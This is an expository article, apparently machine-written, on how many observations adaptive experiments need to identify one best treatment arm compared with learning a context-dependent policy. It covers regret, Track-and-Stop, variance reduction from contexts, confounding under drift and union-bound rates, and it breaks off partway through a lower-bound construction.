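# How much data it takes to choose one best treatment, and how much to learn a policy that depends on context

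## The two answers an adaptive experiment can give

An adaptive experiment is a randomised experiment in which the experimenter changes the chances of receiving each treatment as results come in. A classical trial keeps those chances fixed throughout, say at 50–50 between two drugs. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, gives examples of adaptive experiments with teaching interventions for students and treatments in clinical trials. Statisticians and computer scientists study such experiments as *bandit problems*, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines without knowing which pays best, and they call the treatments *arms*.

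An adaptive experiment can end by choosing a single arm for everybody or a rule that gives different people different arms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment of the first kind, in which an agricultural extension service in India tested six recruitment strategies on about 10,000 participants in 17 waves. It used a design by the economists Kasy and Sautmann that aims to choose a good strategy at the end. For the second kind, *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) tests its method on the blood thinner warfarin, where a doctor would want a rule that sets the dose based on a patient's characteristics.

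Such a rule can give everyone the same arm, so the best rule is worth at least as much as the best arm. The best rule is hard to find, though, because the experimenter has to learn what works for whom from the same participants, and there may be too few of them. Statisticians have worked on finding one best arm since the 1950s, but Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Proportional Response* that until recently almost no one had studied the search for a good rule as a goal separate from treating the participants well.

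### One round of the experiment

Kato, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning*, break a round into four steps.

1. A unit (a patient, a student, a customer) arrives from the population. In principle it has one potential outcome for each of the K arms: what would happen under arm 1, what would happen under arm 2, and so on.
2. The experimenter observes the unit's *context*, meaning the characteristics that are known before treatment, such as age or an earlier diagnosis.
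3. The experimenter assigns one arm, using this context and the full record of earlier units.
4. The experimenter observes the outcome of that arm and of no other.

Data becomes scarce at the last step. A patient who received arm 2 provides no direct information about arm 1, so T participants yield T outcomes, not K times T. Contexts divide these outcomes into smaller groups. With 1,000 participants, four arms and ten equally common contexts, an even assignment leaves about 25 outcomes for each pairing of arm and context.

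*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) separates the three rules that a complete plan for the experiment needs. A sampling rule determines which arm to try next, a stopping rule determines when to stop, and a recommendation rule turns the data into an answer. The answer can be a single arm or a function that returns an arm for each context.

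### An arm is a very simple policy

That function, which maps each context to an arm, is called a *policy*. Its *value* is the average outcome if the whole population followed it. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Li, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) writes this value as V(π) = E[r(c, π(c))], where π is the policy, r(c, a) is the mean outcome of arm a among units with context c, and E averages over contexts, weighting each by how common it is in the population.

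A *constant policy* assigns the same arm in every context, so its value is that arm's mean outcome. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) treats constant policies as members of the same space as all other policies. Picking one best arm and picking a personalised policy are therefore both choices from a list of candidates, called the *policy class*. With K arms, the class has K entries if only constant policies are allowed. If every mapping from contexts to arms is allowed, its size is K raised to the power of the number of contexts, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes. For three arms and ten contexts, that is 59,049 policies.

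Most experimenters would settle for a class in between, such as all rules that switch from one arm to another at a single age. This class includes the constant policies if the cut-off may lie below or above everyone's age. A class without the constant policies is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the best arm. The number of policies is a crude measure of how rich a class is, because many of them may be nearly identical. Kato, Okumura and colleagues instead use the *Natarajan dimension*, which is the largest number of contexts for which the class contains every combination of choices between two arms at each context. The class of constant policies has dimension 1, however many arms there are, and the class of all mappings has a dimension equal to the number of contexts.

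An invented example with two equally common groups and two arms shows the difference in value. Arm 1 beats arm 2 by 0.5 in the first group and loses to it by 0.4 in the second. Only differences matter, so the mean outcome of arm 2 can be set to zero in both groups. There are four possible policies.

| Policy | Mean outcome, first group | Mean outcome, second group | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
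| Arm 1 for everyone | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Arm 1 in the first group, arm 2 in the second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Arm 2 in the first group, arm 1 in the second | 0 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

The best single arm is arm 1, worth (0.5 − 0.4)/2 = 0.05. The best policy is worth 0.5/2 = 0.25. The difference, 0.20, is the *personalisation gain*, which here is four times the value of the best arm.

A *gap* is the difference in mean outcome between the best option and another one. The gap between the arms is only 0.05 on average over the population, but it is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would conclude that the choice of arm hardly matters, when it matters a good deal to everybody. Large gaps take fewer observations to detect than small ones, so the policy in this example is easier to learn than the best arm.

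Personalisation helps only if the best arm changes from one context to another, so effects can differ between groups without producing a gain. If arm 1 had been better by 0.4 in the second group instead of worse, the best policy would choose it for everyone, with a value of 0.45.

### What the experimenter stands to lose

*Simple regret* is the value lost after the experiment because the chosen arm or policy is not the best in its class. *Cumulative regret* is the outcome lost during the experiment because participants received inferior arms. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain when each matters. Cumulative regret matters in a trial for a severe disease, because the participants are ill and a wrong treatment can harm them. Simple regret matters to a cosmetics firm that tests skin cream formulas before selling one,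 because it can accept poor formulas on some testers' skin if the cream it finally sells is good. Minimizing one kind of regret conflicts with minimizing the other, since a tight guarantee on cumulative regret limits how fast simple regret can fall.

Both quantities depend on the benchmark. In the two-group case, an experimenter who recommends arm 1 for everyone has a simple regret of zero if the class contains only constant policies, and 0.20 if it contains all four. If the experimenter assigns 1,000 participants to either arm with equal probability, regardless of group, their outcomes average 0.025. The cumulative regret is then about 25 units of outcome compared with the best arm, and about 225 compared with the best policy. The benchmark can vary even within one paper. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure simple regret against the best policy in the chosen class but cumulative regret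 against the best policy of any kind.

### Fixing the sample or fixing the error

Kaufmann and colleagues define two standard ways to pose this problem precisely. In the *fixed-budget* setting, the number of observations is given in advance, as in a trial with funding for 2,000 patients, and the experimenter tries to make the error as small as possible. In the *fixed-confidence* setting, the tolerated probability of error, δ, is given, and the experimenter tries to reach it with as few observations as possible on average. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to meet the stated guarantee. For two arms, Kaufmann and colleagues proved that the settings are equally hard when outcomes are normally distributed with known variance, but that the fixed-confidence setting is harder when outcomes are yes-or-no.

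The error can also be defined more or less strictly. Bubeck and colleagues object to plain best-arm identification because counting answers only as right or wrong treats a nearly optimal choice the same as a very bad one. The usual remedy is an *(ε, δ) guarantee*, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen option has a value within ε of the best in the class. Setting ε to zero gives *exact identification*, where only the best option counts as correct. Li and colleagues define the guarantee for any policy class, so it covers both arms and policies.

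The tolerance ε has to be small compared with the possible gain from choosing well. If ε is 0.05 in the two-group example, either single arm meets the guarantee, so no experiment is needed. If ε is 0.20 and the class contains all four policies, "arm 1 for everyone" is an acceptable answer, and the experimenter may end up with no personalisation from a study meant to provide it. Comparing the data needed to choose an arm with the data needed to learn a policy therefore means little unless ε is stated for both.

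Theorists report sample complexity in two forms. A *worst-case bound* holds for the hardest problem of a given size, which might be measured by the number of arms and policies. An *instance-dependent bound* uses the gaps and context frequencies of the specific problem, and can be far lower when the gaps are large.

### Three targets that pass for "the best policy"

Researchers who say they want to learn the best policy may mean any of three things, which can require very different amounts of data.

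The most demanding goal is to find the best arm in every context. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pursues this for a finite set of subgroups, each assumed to have a unique best treatment. It requires that the subgroups' probabilities of receiving the wrong recommendation, weighted by their shares of the population, sum to at most δ. This is weaker than getting every subgroup right at once with probability 1 − δ, because it allows a high error probability in a small subgroup. With twenty equally common subgroups and δ = 0.05, an experiment that always failed in one subgroup and never in the others would still meet the condition.

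The *exactly best policy in a class* picks the best arm in every context if the class contains every mapping from contexts to arms and each context has positive probability and a unique best arm. If the class is restricted, its best policy may pick the wrong arm in some contexts. Suppose there are three equally common age bands, and arm 1 beats arm 2 by 0.5 in the youngest, loses by 0.4 in the middle, and wins by 0.3 in the oldest. Suppose also that the only permitted policies give arm 1 below some age and arm 2 above it. The best of these gives arm 1 to the youngest band and arm 2 to everyone else, which improves the average outcome by about 0.17 over giving everyone arm 2. But the oldest band, a third of the population, gets the wrong arm. Choosing freely in each band would raise the improvement to about 0.27.

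Bastani and colleagues also point out that if a treatment makes no difference in some group, no amount of data can certify which arm is right there, because a tiny effect in either direction always remains possible. For a class of problems that includes such groups, the sample complexity of the exactly optimal policy is infinite. Since either arm serves such a group equally well, this seems a strong reason not to make exact identification the default. Bastani and colleagues study a more modest aim, an *improving policy*, which only has to beat the constant policies and may leave some groups on the baseline arm.

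The third target is a *policy within ε of the best on average*. Brunskill and colleagues argue that this is often the realistic target. It allows a suboptimal arm in some rare contexts as long as the policy does well over the whole population. If a group makes up 1% of the population and the wrong arm lowers each member's outcome by 0.3, the mistake lowers the policy's value by 0.003, and an experimenter with ε = 0.01 does not need to correct it. Whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question, because each member of the small group still loses 0.3.

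### One name for different problems

The phrase *contextual best arm identification* refers to two different problems, and Masahiro Kato has co-written papers on both. In *The Role of Contextual Information in Best Arm Identification*, Kato and Ariu (2021) look for the one arm with the highest mean outcome over the whole population. They use contexts only to explain part of the variation in outcomes, which can make the comparison of averages more precise. Kato, Okumura and colleagues use the phrase for finding the best arm for each context, and mention the other usage in passing. In the two-group example, the correct answer is "arm 1" for Kato and Ariu's problem and "arm 1 in the first group, arm 2 in the second" for the other.

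Kato, Okumura and colleagues state their aim for each context but measure error by simple regret averaged over the population and relative to a policy class, which is the more forgiving standard. Li and colleagues use almost the same phrase for finding a near-optimal policy in a class. A paper's definitions of its recommendation rule and error are therefore a much better guide to its target than its title.

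Confusing the two can lead to a serious mistake about sample size. Kato and Ariu proved that using contexts lowers the number of observations needed in their problem or leaves it unchanged. A reader who took this for a result about choosing an arm for each context would wrongly conclude that personalisation never requires extra data.

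## How many observations it takes to find one best arm

To find the best arm, the experimenter compares average outcomes, so the number of observations needed depends on how large the gap between the arms' true means is relative to the noise in the outcomes. The simplest case has two arms, equal assignment, and outcomes that scatter around each arm's mean with a standard deviation of 1. After n participants, each arm has n/2 outcomes, so its average has a variance of 2/n. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/n, so it is typically off from the true gap Δ by about 2/√n.

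This error equals the gap when n = 4/Δ². At that point the better arm has the higher average about 84% of the time, which few experimenters would accept. Getting it right 95% of the time takes 2.7 times as many participants, and 99% takes 5.4 times as many. For a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation, an experimenter needs about 400 participants for 84%, 1,080 for 95% and 2,160 for 99%. Halving the gap quadruples all three numbers. The arms in the earlier example with two groups differ by 0.05 on average, so with unit noise an experimenter would need about 4,300 participants to pick the better one 95% of the time.

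### Dropping arms that fall behind

With K arms, an equal split gives the clearly inferior arms as many participants as the arms that could still be best. *Successive elimination* avoids this. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour analysed it in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2006).

1. Assign one participant to every arm that is still in the running.
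2. Update each arm's average and the margin of error around it. After t rounds, the margin is roughly √(log(Kt²/δ)/t).
3. Drop every arm whose average lies more than two margins below the highest average.
4. Repeat until one arm remains, and recommend it.

The margin must be wider than in an ordinary trial because the experimenter looks at K averages after every round, and each look is another chance to be misled. The factor Kt² inside the logarithm accounts for all these looks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within its margin of the true mean for the whole experiment. The best arm then survives, since its average cannot trail another by more than two margins. An arm with gap Δₐ drops out by the time the margin has shrunk to a quarter of the gap, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δₐ², up to a logarithmic factor.

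The total number of observations is therefore roughly the sum of 1/Δₐ² over the arms. For the best arm, Δₐ is the gap to its closest rival, because the best arm has to be sampled until that rival is eliminated. Suppose arms 2, 3 and 4 fall short of arm 1 by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The sum is 100 + 100 + 11 + 4 = 215. If all four arms had to be sampled until the end, it would be 400.

An arm that nearly ties with the best one can keep successive elimination running almost indefinitely. If the experimenter will accept any arm within ε of the best, they can use *median elimination*, from the same paper. In each phase, the experimenter tries every remaining arm equally often and drops the half with the lower averages. Later phases have to be more precise, so the number of observations per arm grows by a factor of about 16/9 from one phase to the next. Because the number of arms halves, each phase needs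 about 8/9 as many observations as the one before, apart from a slowly growing factor, and the total stays within a constant multiple of K·log(1/δ)/ε².

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. In the hard problems, one arm is slightly better than the others, which are all equal. To rule out the possibility that one of the others is actually the best by a similar amount, the experimenter must try each of them about log(1/δ)/ε² times.

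The rate shows how the required number of observations grows, but it is a poor guide to how many participants to recruit. With ten arms, outcomes between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, median elimination uses about 30,600 observations per arm in its first phase alone. Trying each arm 1,200 times and picking the highest average meets the same guarantee. The observations this simple method needs per arm grow with the logarithm of K, which median elimination avoids, but median elimination's constants are so much larger that it would need fewer observations only with an astronomical number of arms.

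### The least data that any method needs

Mannor and Tsitsiklis's bound covers the worst case. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) derived an instance-dependent lower bound in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. They used a change-of-measure argument, which compares how the same method would behave under two different truths.

Suppose the true means are μ, and arm 1 is the best. Now imagine another set of means, λ, under which a different arm is the best. A method that errs with probability at most δ on every problem must recommend arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ if the truth is μ, and at most δ if the truth is λ. It can behave so differently only if the data look different in the two cases. Each outcome of arm a contributes on average d(μₐ, λₐ) of evidence for μ against λ. Here d is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily observations tell two distributions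 apart. For normal outcomes with variance σ², it equals (μₐ − λₐ)²/(2σ²). If Nₐ is the number of times the method tries arm a, then

Σₐ E[Nₐ] · d(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ). The right-hand side is the evidence that the required confidence demands. It is 2.65 for δ = 0.05 and close to log(1/δ) when δ is very small.

This inequality has to hold for every λ with a different best arm, including the one that is hardest to rule out. Garivier and Kaufmann's step was to apply it to all of these alternatives at once. If w₁, …, w_K are the shares of participants that go to each arm, the best possible shares give

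1/T*(μ) = max over w of [ min over λ of Σₐ wₐ · d(μₐ, λₐ) ].

The minimum selects the alternative hardest to distinguish from the true problem, and the maximum selects the shares of observations that gather evidence against it fastest. They call T*(μ) the *characteristic time* and prove that the expected number of observations is at least T*(μ) · kl(δ, 1 − δ). The same reasoning applies to a policy class, but the alternatives are then problems in which a different policy is best.

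With two arms and unit noise, the most confusable alternative moves both means to their midpoint. Each mean shifts by Δ/2, so each outcome contributes Δ²/8 of evidence, and T* = 8/Δ². For δ = 0.05 the lower bound is 21.2/Δ², about twice the 10.8/Δ² from the simple calculation at the start. That calculation set the sample size for a known gap, whereas the bound applies to methods that must be reliable whatever the gap is. The relative difference between the two results shrinks as δ gets smaller.

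In the example with four arms, Garivier and Kaufmann's equations give T* = 832 for normal outcomes with unit variance. The corresponding shares of observations are close to those from successive elimination if we ignore its logarithmic factors.

| Arm | Gap to arm 1 | Equal assignment | Successive elimination, roughly | Optimal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 25% | 46% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 25% | 46% | 48% |
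| 3 | 0.3 | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 25% | 2% | 1% |

For δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 2,200 participants with the optimal shares and 4,240 with equal assignment. An experiment with only arms 1 and 2 would need at least 2,120. Adding two clearly inferior arms therefore raises the bound by only about 4%, as long as the experimenter stops using them early. Extra arms raise the bound much more when they are nearly as good as the best one. If nine arms all trail the best one by the same Δ, T* is 32/Δ², four times the value for two arms.

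Garivier and Kaufmann also gave a method, *Track-and-Stop*, that reaches the bound in the limit as δ goes to zero. After each outcome, the experimenter re-estimates the means, computes the shares that would be optimal if those estimates were correct, and assigns the next participant to an arm that has fallen behind its share. Every arm also gets a minimum number of trials, because otherwise an unlucky early estimate could keep a good arm from being tried often enough to correct the estimate. The experiment stops once the observed outcomes are sufficiently more likely under the estimated means than under any means with a different best arm.

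This settles the fixed-confidence problem for small δ, provided that one arm is strictly the best. If two arms tie for first place, the standard analysis of Track-and-Stop gives no finite target for the number of observations, just as exact identification had none for a group in which the treatment makes no difference. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) modifies the method for experimenters who know how many arms tie. Experimenters rarely know this, so accepting any arm within ε of the best is usually more practical. For a fixed budget, theorists had no comparable matching bounds when *Open Problem* (2023) posed the question.

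### How contexts reduce the noise

Some of the variation around an arm's mean, which the calculations so far treat as noise, is predictable. In a trial of teaching methods, a pupil's test score from last year is a good predictor of this year's score under any method. An experimenter who records the earlier score can subtract the predictable part and compare the arms on what is left, even if every pupil will eventually get the same method.

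Kato and Ariu worked out how much this can save. Let ζₓ be the share of the population with context x, and let the assignment shares w now depend on the context. Their characteristic time is given by

1/T* = max over w of [ min over λ of Σₓ ζₓ Σₐ wₐ,ₓ · d(μₐ,ₓ, λₐ,ₓ) ],

where λ ranges over problems in which a different arm has the highest average over the whole population. There are two reasons why, as mentioned earlier, contexts never raise the bound. An outcome together with its context distinguishes two problems at least as well as the outcome alone. The experimenter can also use the same shares in every context, so having the freedom to vary them cannot hurt.

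For two arms with normally distributed outcomes and contexts, the saving has a simple form. If the context has correlation ρ with an arm's outcome, it accounts for a share ρ² of the variance and leaves σ²(1 − ρ²) as noise. With σ₁′ and σ₂′ for the two standard deviations that remain, Kato and Ariu's bound is

E[τ] ≥ 2(σ₁′ + σ₂′)²/Δ² · kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where τ is the number of participants. Suppose the original variances are 1 and the context has correlation 0.7 with the outcomes of both arms. It then removes 49% of the noise variance, and 2(σ₁′ + σ₂′)² falls from 8 to 4.08. For a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops from 2,120 participants to about 1,080. Weak predictors do much less, since a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

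The experimenter can get this saving without knowing which arm is best in any particular context. Kato and Ariu point out that running a separate Track-and-Stop in each context would be wasteful, because only the population average has to be accurate. Uncertainty about one context matters only to the extent that it affects that average. The evidence threshold at which their method stops also does not depend on the number of contexts.

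### When the mix of contexts is itself uncertain

Kato and Ariu's bound compares only problems that share one distribution of contexts, so it treats that distribution as known. In their example with normal distributions, the experimenter also knows the mean of the context and its correlation with each arm's outcome. Often the experimenter can learn about the distribution of contexts only from the participants. If a treatment helps old people more than young people, a sample with too many old people will overstate its average effect, even if the experimenter measures the effect at each age precisely.

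Cho and Kallus (2026), in *Exploration in the Limit*, studied best-arm identification in this situation. In their formula for two arms, the variance of the treatment effect across contexts joins the noise that contexts leave over. The quantity that multiplies log(1/δ) becomes

2 · { E[(√v₁(X) + √v₂(X))²] + Var(effect at X) } / Δ²,

where v₁(X) and v₂(X) are the outcome variances of the two arms among people with context X. If the correlation is 0.7 for both arms and the outcome variances are equal, then the context moves both outcomes together. The effect is the same for everyone, the extra term is zero, and the whole saving remains. If the correlations are 0.7 and −0.7, the context raises one outcome while lowering the other. The effect then has a variance of (0.7 + 0.7)² = 1.96. The expression in braces is 2.04 + 1.96 = 4, exactly what it would be without contexts, and the saving is gone.

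Such an extreme case is probably rare. In the earlier two-group example, the effects are 0.5 and −0.4, which have a variance of about 0.20. With unit noise inside each group, this raises the expression in braces from 4 to 4.20, or by 5%. Even this increase disappears if the experimenter can get the population's mix of contexts from another source, such as a patient register or a website's visitor records.

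Cho and Kallus's method can also use complicated contexts without biasing the comparison between arms. For each participant and each arm, it starts with a predicted outcome, which can come from any machine-learning model fitted to earlier participants. If the participant actually received that arm, the method adds the prediction error divided by the probability with which the experimenter assigned the arm. The result is the participant's score for that arm. An arm's average score is an unbiased estimate of its mean outcome even if the model is bad, because the experimenter knows the assignment probabilities. A bad model does make the estimate less precise, so the experiment needs more participants.

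They tested this on simulated experiments with yes-or-no outcomes and contexts made up of four numbers. In the harder experiment, which had four arms with success rates between 40% and 50%, their method with contexts needed about 20% fewer participants than the next best method. With five arms and a clearer winner, it needed about 10% fewer. The method's guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because the error probability is guaranteed to stay below the limit only as the minimum length of the experiment grows. In the simulations, however, no method picked a wrong arm more than 2% of the time, although the limit was 10%.

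How much contexts help also depends on when the experimenter sees them. Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues (2021), in *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations*, studied the related task of finding every arm that beats a control. The experimenter might choose the next participant's subpopulation, observe it before assigning an arm, observe it only afterwards, or never learn it. They proved that the characteristic time stays the same or rises with each step down this list. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptivity and Confounding in Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, showed that observing the context before assignment is no better in the limit than observing it afterwards in their model, where contexts arrive at random and the noise is the same in all of them. In that model, contexts help only in the analysis, so an experimenter could assign arms without looking at them.

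### When the contexts drift during the experiment

The savings above assume that participants arrive in random order. Many experiments run through weekdays and weekends, or through a change of season, and the mix of contexts changes. In a classical trial, the raw averages of the arms stay comparable because every arm gets the same share of each day's participants. In an adaptive experiment those shares change as well, so the averages are no longer comparable, a problem called *confounding*.

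In an invented example, a shop tests two page designs, arms 1 and 2, on 1,000 weekday visitors and 1,000 weekend visitors. Arm 1 is better by five percentage points every day, but visitors buy much less at weekends. The shop starts with an equal split, sees that arm 1 is ahead, and gives it 90% of the weekend visitors.

| | Weekday visitors | Share who buy | Weekend visitors | Share who buy | Raw average |
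|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 500 | 50% | 900 | 20% | 31% |
| Arm 2 | 500 | 45% | 100 | 15% | 40% |

The better arm now looks worse by nine points because the shop correctly favoured it. More visitors in the same proportions would not reduce this error, which comes from the mix of days rather than from noise. Comparing the arms separately on weekdays and weekends, then averaging the two differences, gives the true lead of five points.

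In this example, the shop has enough data to correct its mistake afterwards, but that isn't guaranteed. *Thompson sampling*, a popular method, assigns participants to each arm with the current probability that the arm is best. Qin and Russo analysed a version that ignores contexts. They proved that in an experiment with two arms and two days, its expected simple regret can stay above a fixed positive amount however many participants take part, even if outcomes contain no noise. The method can stop assigning participants to an arm that does badly on the first day, which leaves no data on how that arm does on the second.

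In the same paper, they proposed a fix called *deconfounded Thompson sampling*, with an extra step that sends more participants to the leading arm's strongest rivals. A later version, *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022), left this step out of the basic method, which works as follows.

1. Start with a statistical model of each arm's mean outcome in each context, and update it after every outcome.
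2. Weight the contexts by their known shares in the target population to get a probability distribution for each arm's population average.
3. Assign the next participant to each arm with the probability that this arm has the highest population average.
4. At the end, recommend the arm with the highest expected population average.

The assignment in step 3 ignores the context of the participant who has just arrived. If arm 1 does well on Monday, ordinary Thompson sampling would quickly assign almost everyone to it. The deconfounded version accounts for the other six days, which count equally and about which Monday's data may reveal little, so the assignment probabilities stay closer to even. They become lopsided only when the data are enough to support a conclusion about the whole week.

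Qin and Russo simulated a week with 100 participants a day. Deconfounded Thompson sampling found a nearly optimal arm by the end, as did equal assignment and a form of successive elimination. Ordinary Thompson sampling did not, even though every method used the same correct analysis to make its final choice, because it had not collected the data that the analysis needed. All the methods succeeded when the same days came in random order, which suggests that the drift caused the failure.

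Correcting the analysis doesn't always fix the design. The simulation included a method that adjusts for contexts properly and then always assigns the arm with the highest plausible population average, an approach known as an *upper confidence bound*. It also failed, because trying an arm repeatedly on Monday doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other days, so the same arm can keep the highest plausible average all day while the others go untested. Thompson sampling avoids this because it assigns arms at random, and every arm that could still be the best keeps getting some participants.

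Even with this repair, if Sunday comes last and may differ from the other days, no method can be sure before Sunday which arm is best for the whole week, however many people take part on Monday. The experimenter also has to know the population's mix of contexts and record whatever causes the drift. Qin and Russo suggest treating time as a context when the cause is unknown, but the result then depends on assumptions about how abruptly outcomes can change. An experimenter who does not trust those assumptions can keep the assignment shares fixed and accept a less efficient experiment.

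If the mix of contexts is representative by the end of the experiment, contexts add little to the number of participants needed. Qin and Russo's upper bound on expected simple regret shrinks roughly as σ√(K/T), where T is the number of participants. About Kσ²/ε² participants are therefore enough for an expected loss of ε, the same dependence on K and ε as in the worst-case rate without contexts. The bound grows at most logarithmically with the number of characteristics in the context, so Qin and Russo advise experimenters who want a single arm to adjust for very detailed contexts. This advice does not apply to personalised policies, because the usual bounds for learning those grow much faster with the number of characteristics.

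## Why a policy needs more data in the worst case

To learn a policy, an experimenter has to find which treatment is best in each context, rather than just the one that is best on average over the population. How much more data this takes depends mainly on how many policies the experimenter chooses among, and a short calculation gives the worst case.

### Estimating every policy from the same participants

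Suppose the experimenter assigns each participant to one of the K arms with equal probability and never changes these probabilities. Each outcome is then evidence about every policy that would have assigned that participant the same arm. For each policy, a participant's score is K times the outcome if the participant received the arm the policy would have chosen, and zero otherwise. A match has probability 1/K, so multiplying by K makes up for the zeros, and the average score is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value.

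To compare two policies, the experimenter subtracts one average score from the other. A participant affects the difference only if the policies disagree about that participant and the participant happened to receive one of the two arms in dispute. If the policies disagree on a share q of the population, this has probability 2q/K, and the participant then adds or subtracts K times the outcome. If the mean square of the outcomes is at most 1, the variance of the difference after n participants is at most

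K² · (2q/K) / n = 2Kq/n.

Li and colleagues give a general formula for the variance under any assignment probabilities, which reduces to 2Kq/n when the probabilities are equal. The variance grows with the number of arms because each participant tries only one, but it does not depend on the number of contexts. If the averages are roughly normal, the estimated difference is off by more than ε in a given direction with probability at most exp(−nε²/(4K)). About 4K·log(1/δ)/ε² participants are therefore enough to choose between two policies, regardless of the number of contexts.

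With a larger class, the experimenter recommends the policy with the highest average score. This choice loses more than ε only if some policy that is worse than the best by more than ε has overtaken it. Each bad policy does so with probability at most exp(−nε²/(4K)), and the probability that at least one of them does is no larger than the sum of these probabilities. This last step is the *union bound*. For a class Π with |Π| policies, the sum is at most |Π|·exp(−nε²/(4K)), which equals δ when

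n = 4K · log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

The number of participants needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, so each doubling of the class adds the same number of participants, about 1,100 with four arms and ε = 0.1. An experimenter who chooses among the four constant policies with δ = 0.05 needs about 7,000 participants. If there are fifty contexts and any mapping from contexts to arms is allowed, the class has 4⁵⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. That is 98 more doublings, which raises the requirement to about 116,000.

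The normal approximation slightly understates the chance of extreme averages, because scores can be K times the outcome. Li and colleagues allow assignment probabilities much smaller than 1/K, which makes the problem worse, so one of their methods replaces the plain average with an estimate less sensitive to extreme scores.

### Fifty contexts and no restriction

With |C| contexts, the unrestricted class has K^|C| policies, so log|Π| = |C|·log K. The number of contexts enters the sample size through this term. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors such as log K, Li and colleagues give the worst-case sample complexity of the unrestricted class as

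K · (|C| + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The rate for finding one best arm is K·log(1/δ)/ε². An experimenter could also search for the best arm separately in each context. Each search needs K·log(1/δ)/ε² participants from its context, so the total is |C|·K·log(1/δ)/ε² if the contexts are equally common. The table compares the three rates for four arms and fifty contexts, in units of K/ε².

| Task | δ = 0.05 | Multiple of one arm | δ = 10⁻⁶ | Multiple of one arm |
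|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best arm | 3.0 | 1 | 13.8 | 1 |
| Policy within ε of the best on average | 53.0 | 18 | 63.8 | 5 |
| Separate search in every context | 150 | 50 | 691 | 50 |

At the usual 5% error probability, learning the policy takes about 18 times as much data as choosing a single arm. At an error probability of one in a million, it takes about 5 times as much, because the sample for one arm has more than quadrupled while the sample for the policy has grown by only a fifth. Keeping the factor log K and counting the four constant policies in the same way changes the ratios slightly, to 16.5 and 5.5.

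These are worst-case figures for the same ε in both tasks, and problems with larger gaps can need much less data.

### Why the number of contexts adds to the confidence term

Li and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that running a separate search in each context is not the best approach, since it seems natural. Comparing two policies takes K·log(1/δ)/ε² participants. For a class Π of policies, log(1/δ) becomes log(|Π|/δ) = log|Π| + log(1/δ), so log|Π| is added to log(1/δ) instead of multiplying it.

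The statistical reason is that errors in different contexts rarely all occur together. Suppose fifty contexts are equally common and choosing the wrong arm in any of them causes an average loss of 5ε there. The policy's average loss then exceeds ε only if it is wrong in more than ten contexts. If the experimenter picks the wrong arm in each context with probability 10%, independently of the others, the expected number of mistakes is five and the probability of more than ten is below 1%, so the policy meets the average guarantee with more than 99% confidence. With a 5% error rate in each context, it fails to meet the guarantee only about three times in 100,000.

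The choice of a single arm has no such protection, because one unlucky comparison can lead to a worse treatment for the whole population. All the confidence has to come from making that comparison precise, which takes K·log(1/δ)/ε² participants. For a policy, most of the data goes into keeping the expected number of mistakes small, which takes about K/ε² participants in each context. Guarding against an unusually bad run then takes no more extra data than a single comparison would need.

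As δ goes to zero, the data needed per unit of log(1/δ) therefore approaches K/ε² for both tasks, and the ratio between them approaches 1. This limit matters little in practice, because with fifty contexts, learning a policy still takes twice as much data as choosing an arm when δ is about 2 × 10⁻²², a standard no one uses in experiments. At ordinary error probabilities, the number of contexts accounts for most of the data a policy needs.

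The separate searches need more data partly because they give a stronger guarantee. They find a nearly best arm in any given context with probability 1 − δ, while a policy can be good on average without meeting that standard in every context. To be right in all fifty contexts at once, the experimenter would have to run each search with an error probability of δ/50, and the total for δ = 0.05 would rise from 150 units to about 345. An experimenter who must give a guarantee for each group, and not only for the population as a whole, needs roughly this much data.

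### Hiding a different best arm in each context

The union bound shows that a certain amount of data is enough, but a better method might need less. Li and colleagues therefore also constructed problems on which no method can succeed with less.

All contexts in these problems are equally common. In each context, one arm has a mean outcome of 8ε and the others have a mean of zero, with noise of standard deviation 1. Any arm can be the good one in any context, so there is one such problem for each policy in the unrestricted class. Knowing which arm is good in one context doesn't help identify the good arm in another.

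1. A policy that picks the wrong arm in a share q of the contexts loses 8εq. It is within ε of the best only if it is wrong in at most an eighth of them.
2. A method that achieves this with probability above 5/6 must therefore find the right arm with probability above 5/8 in at least an eighth of the contexts.
3. Take one of these contexts and imagine a second problem, in which another arm there is just as good as the best one. A method that treats the arms alike would now choose the original arm at most half the time.
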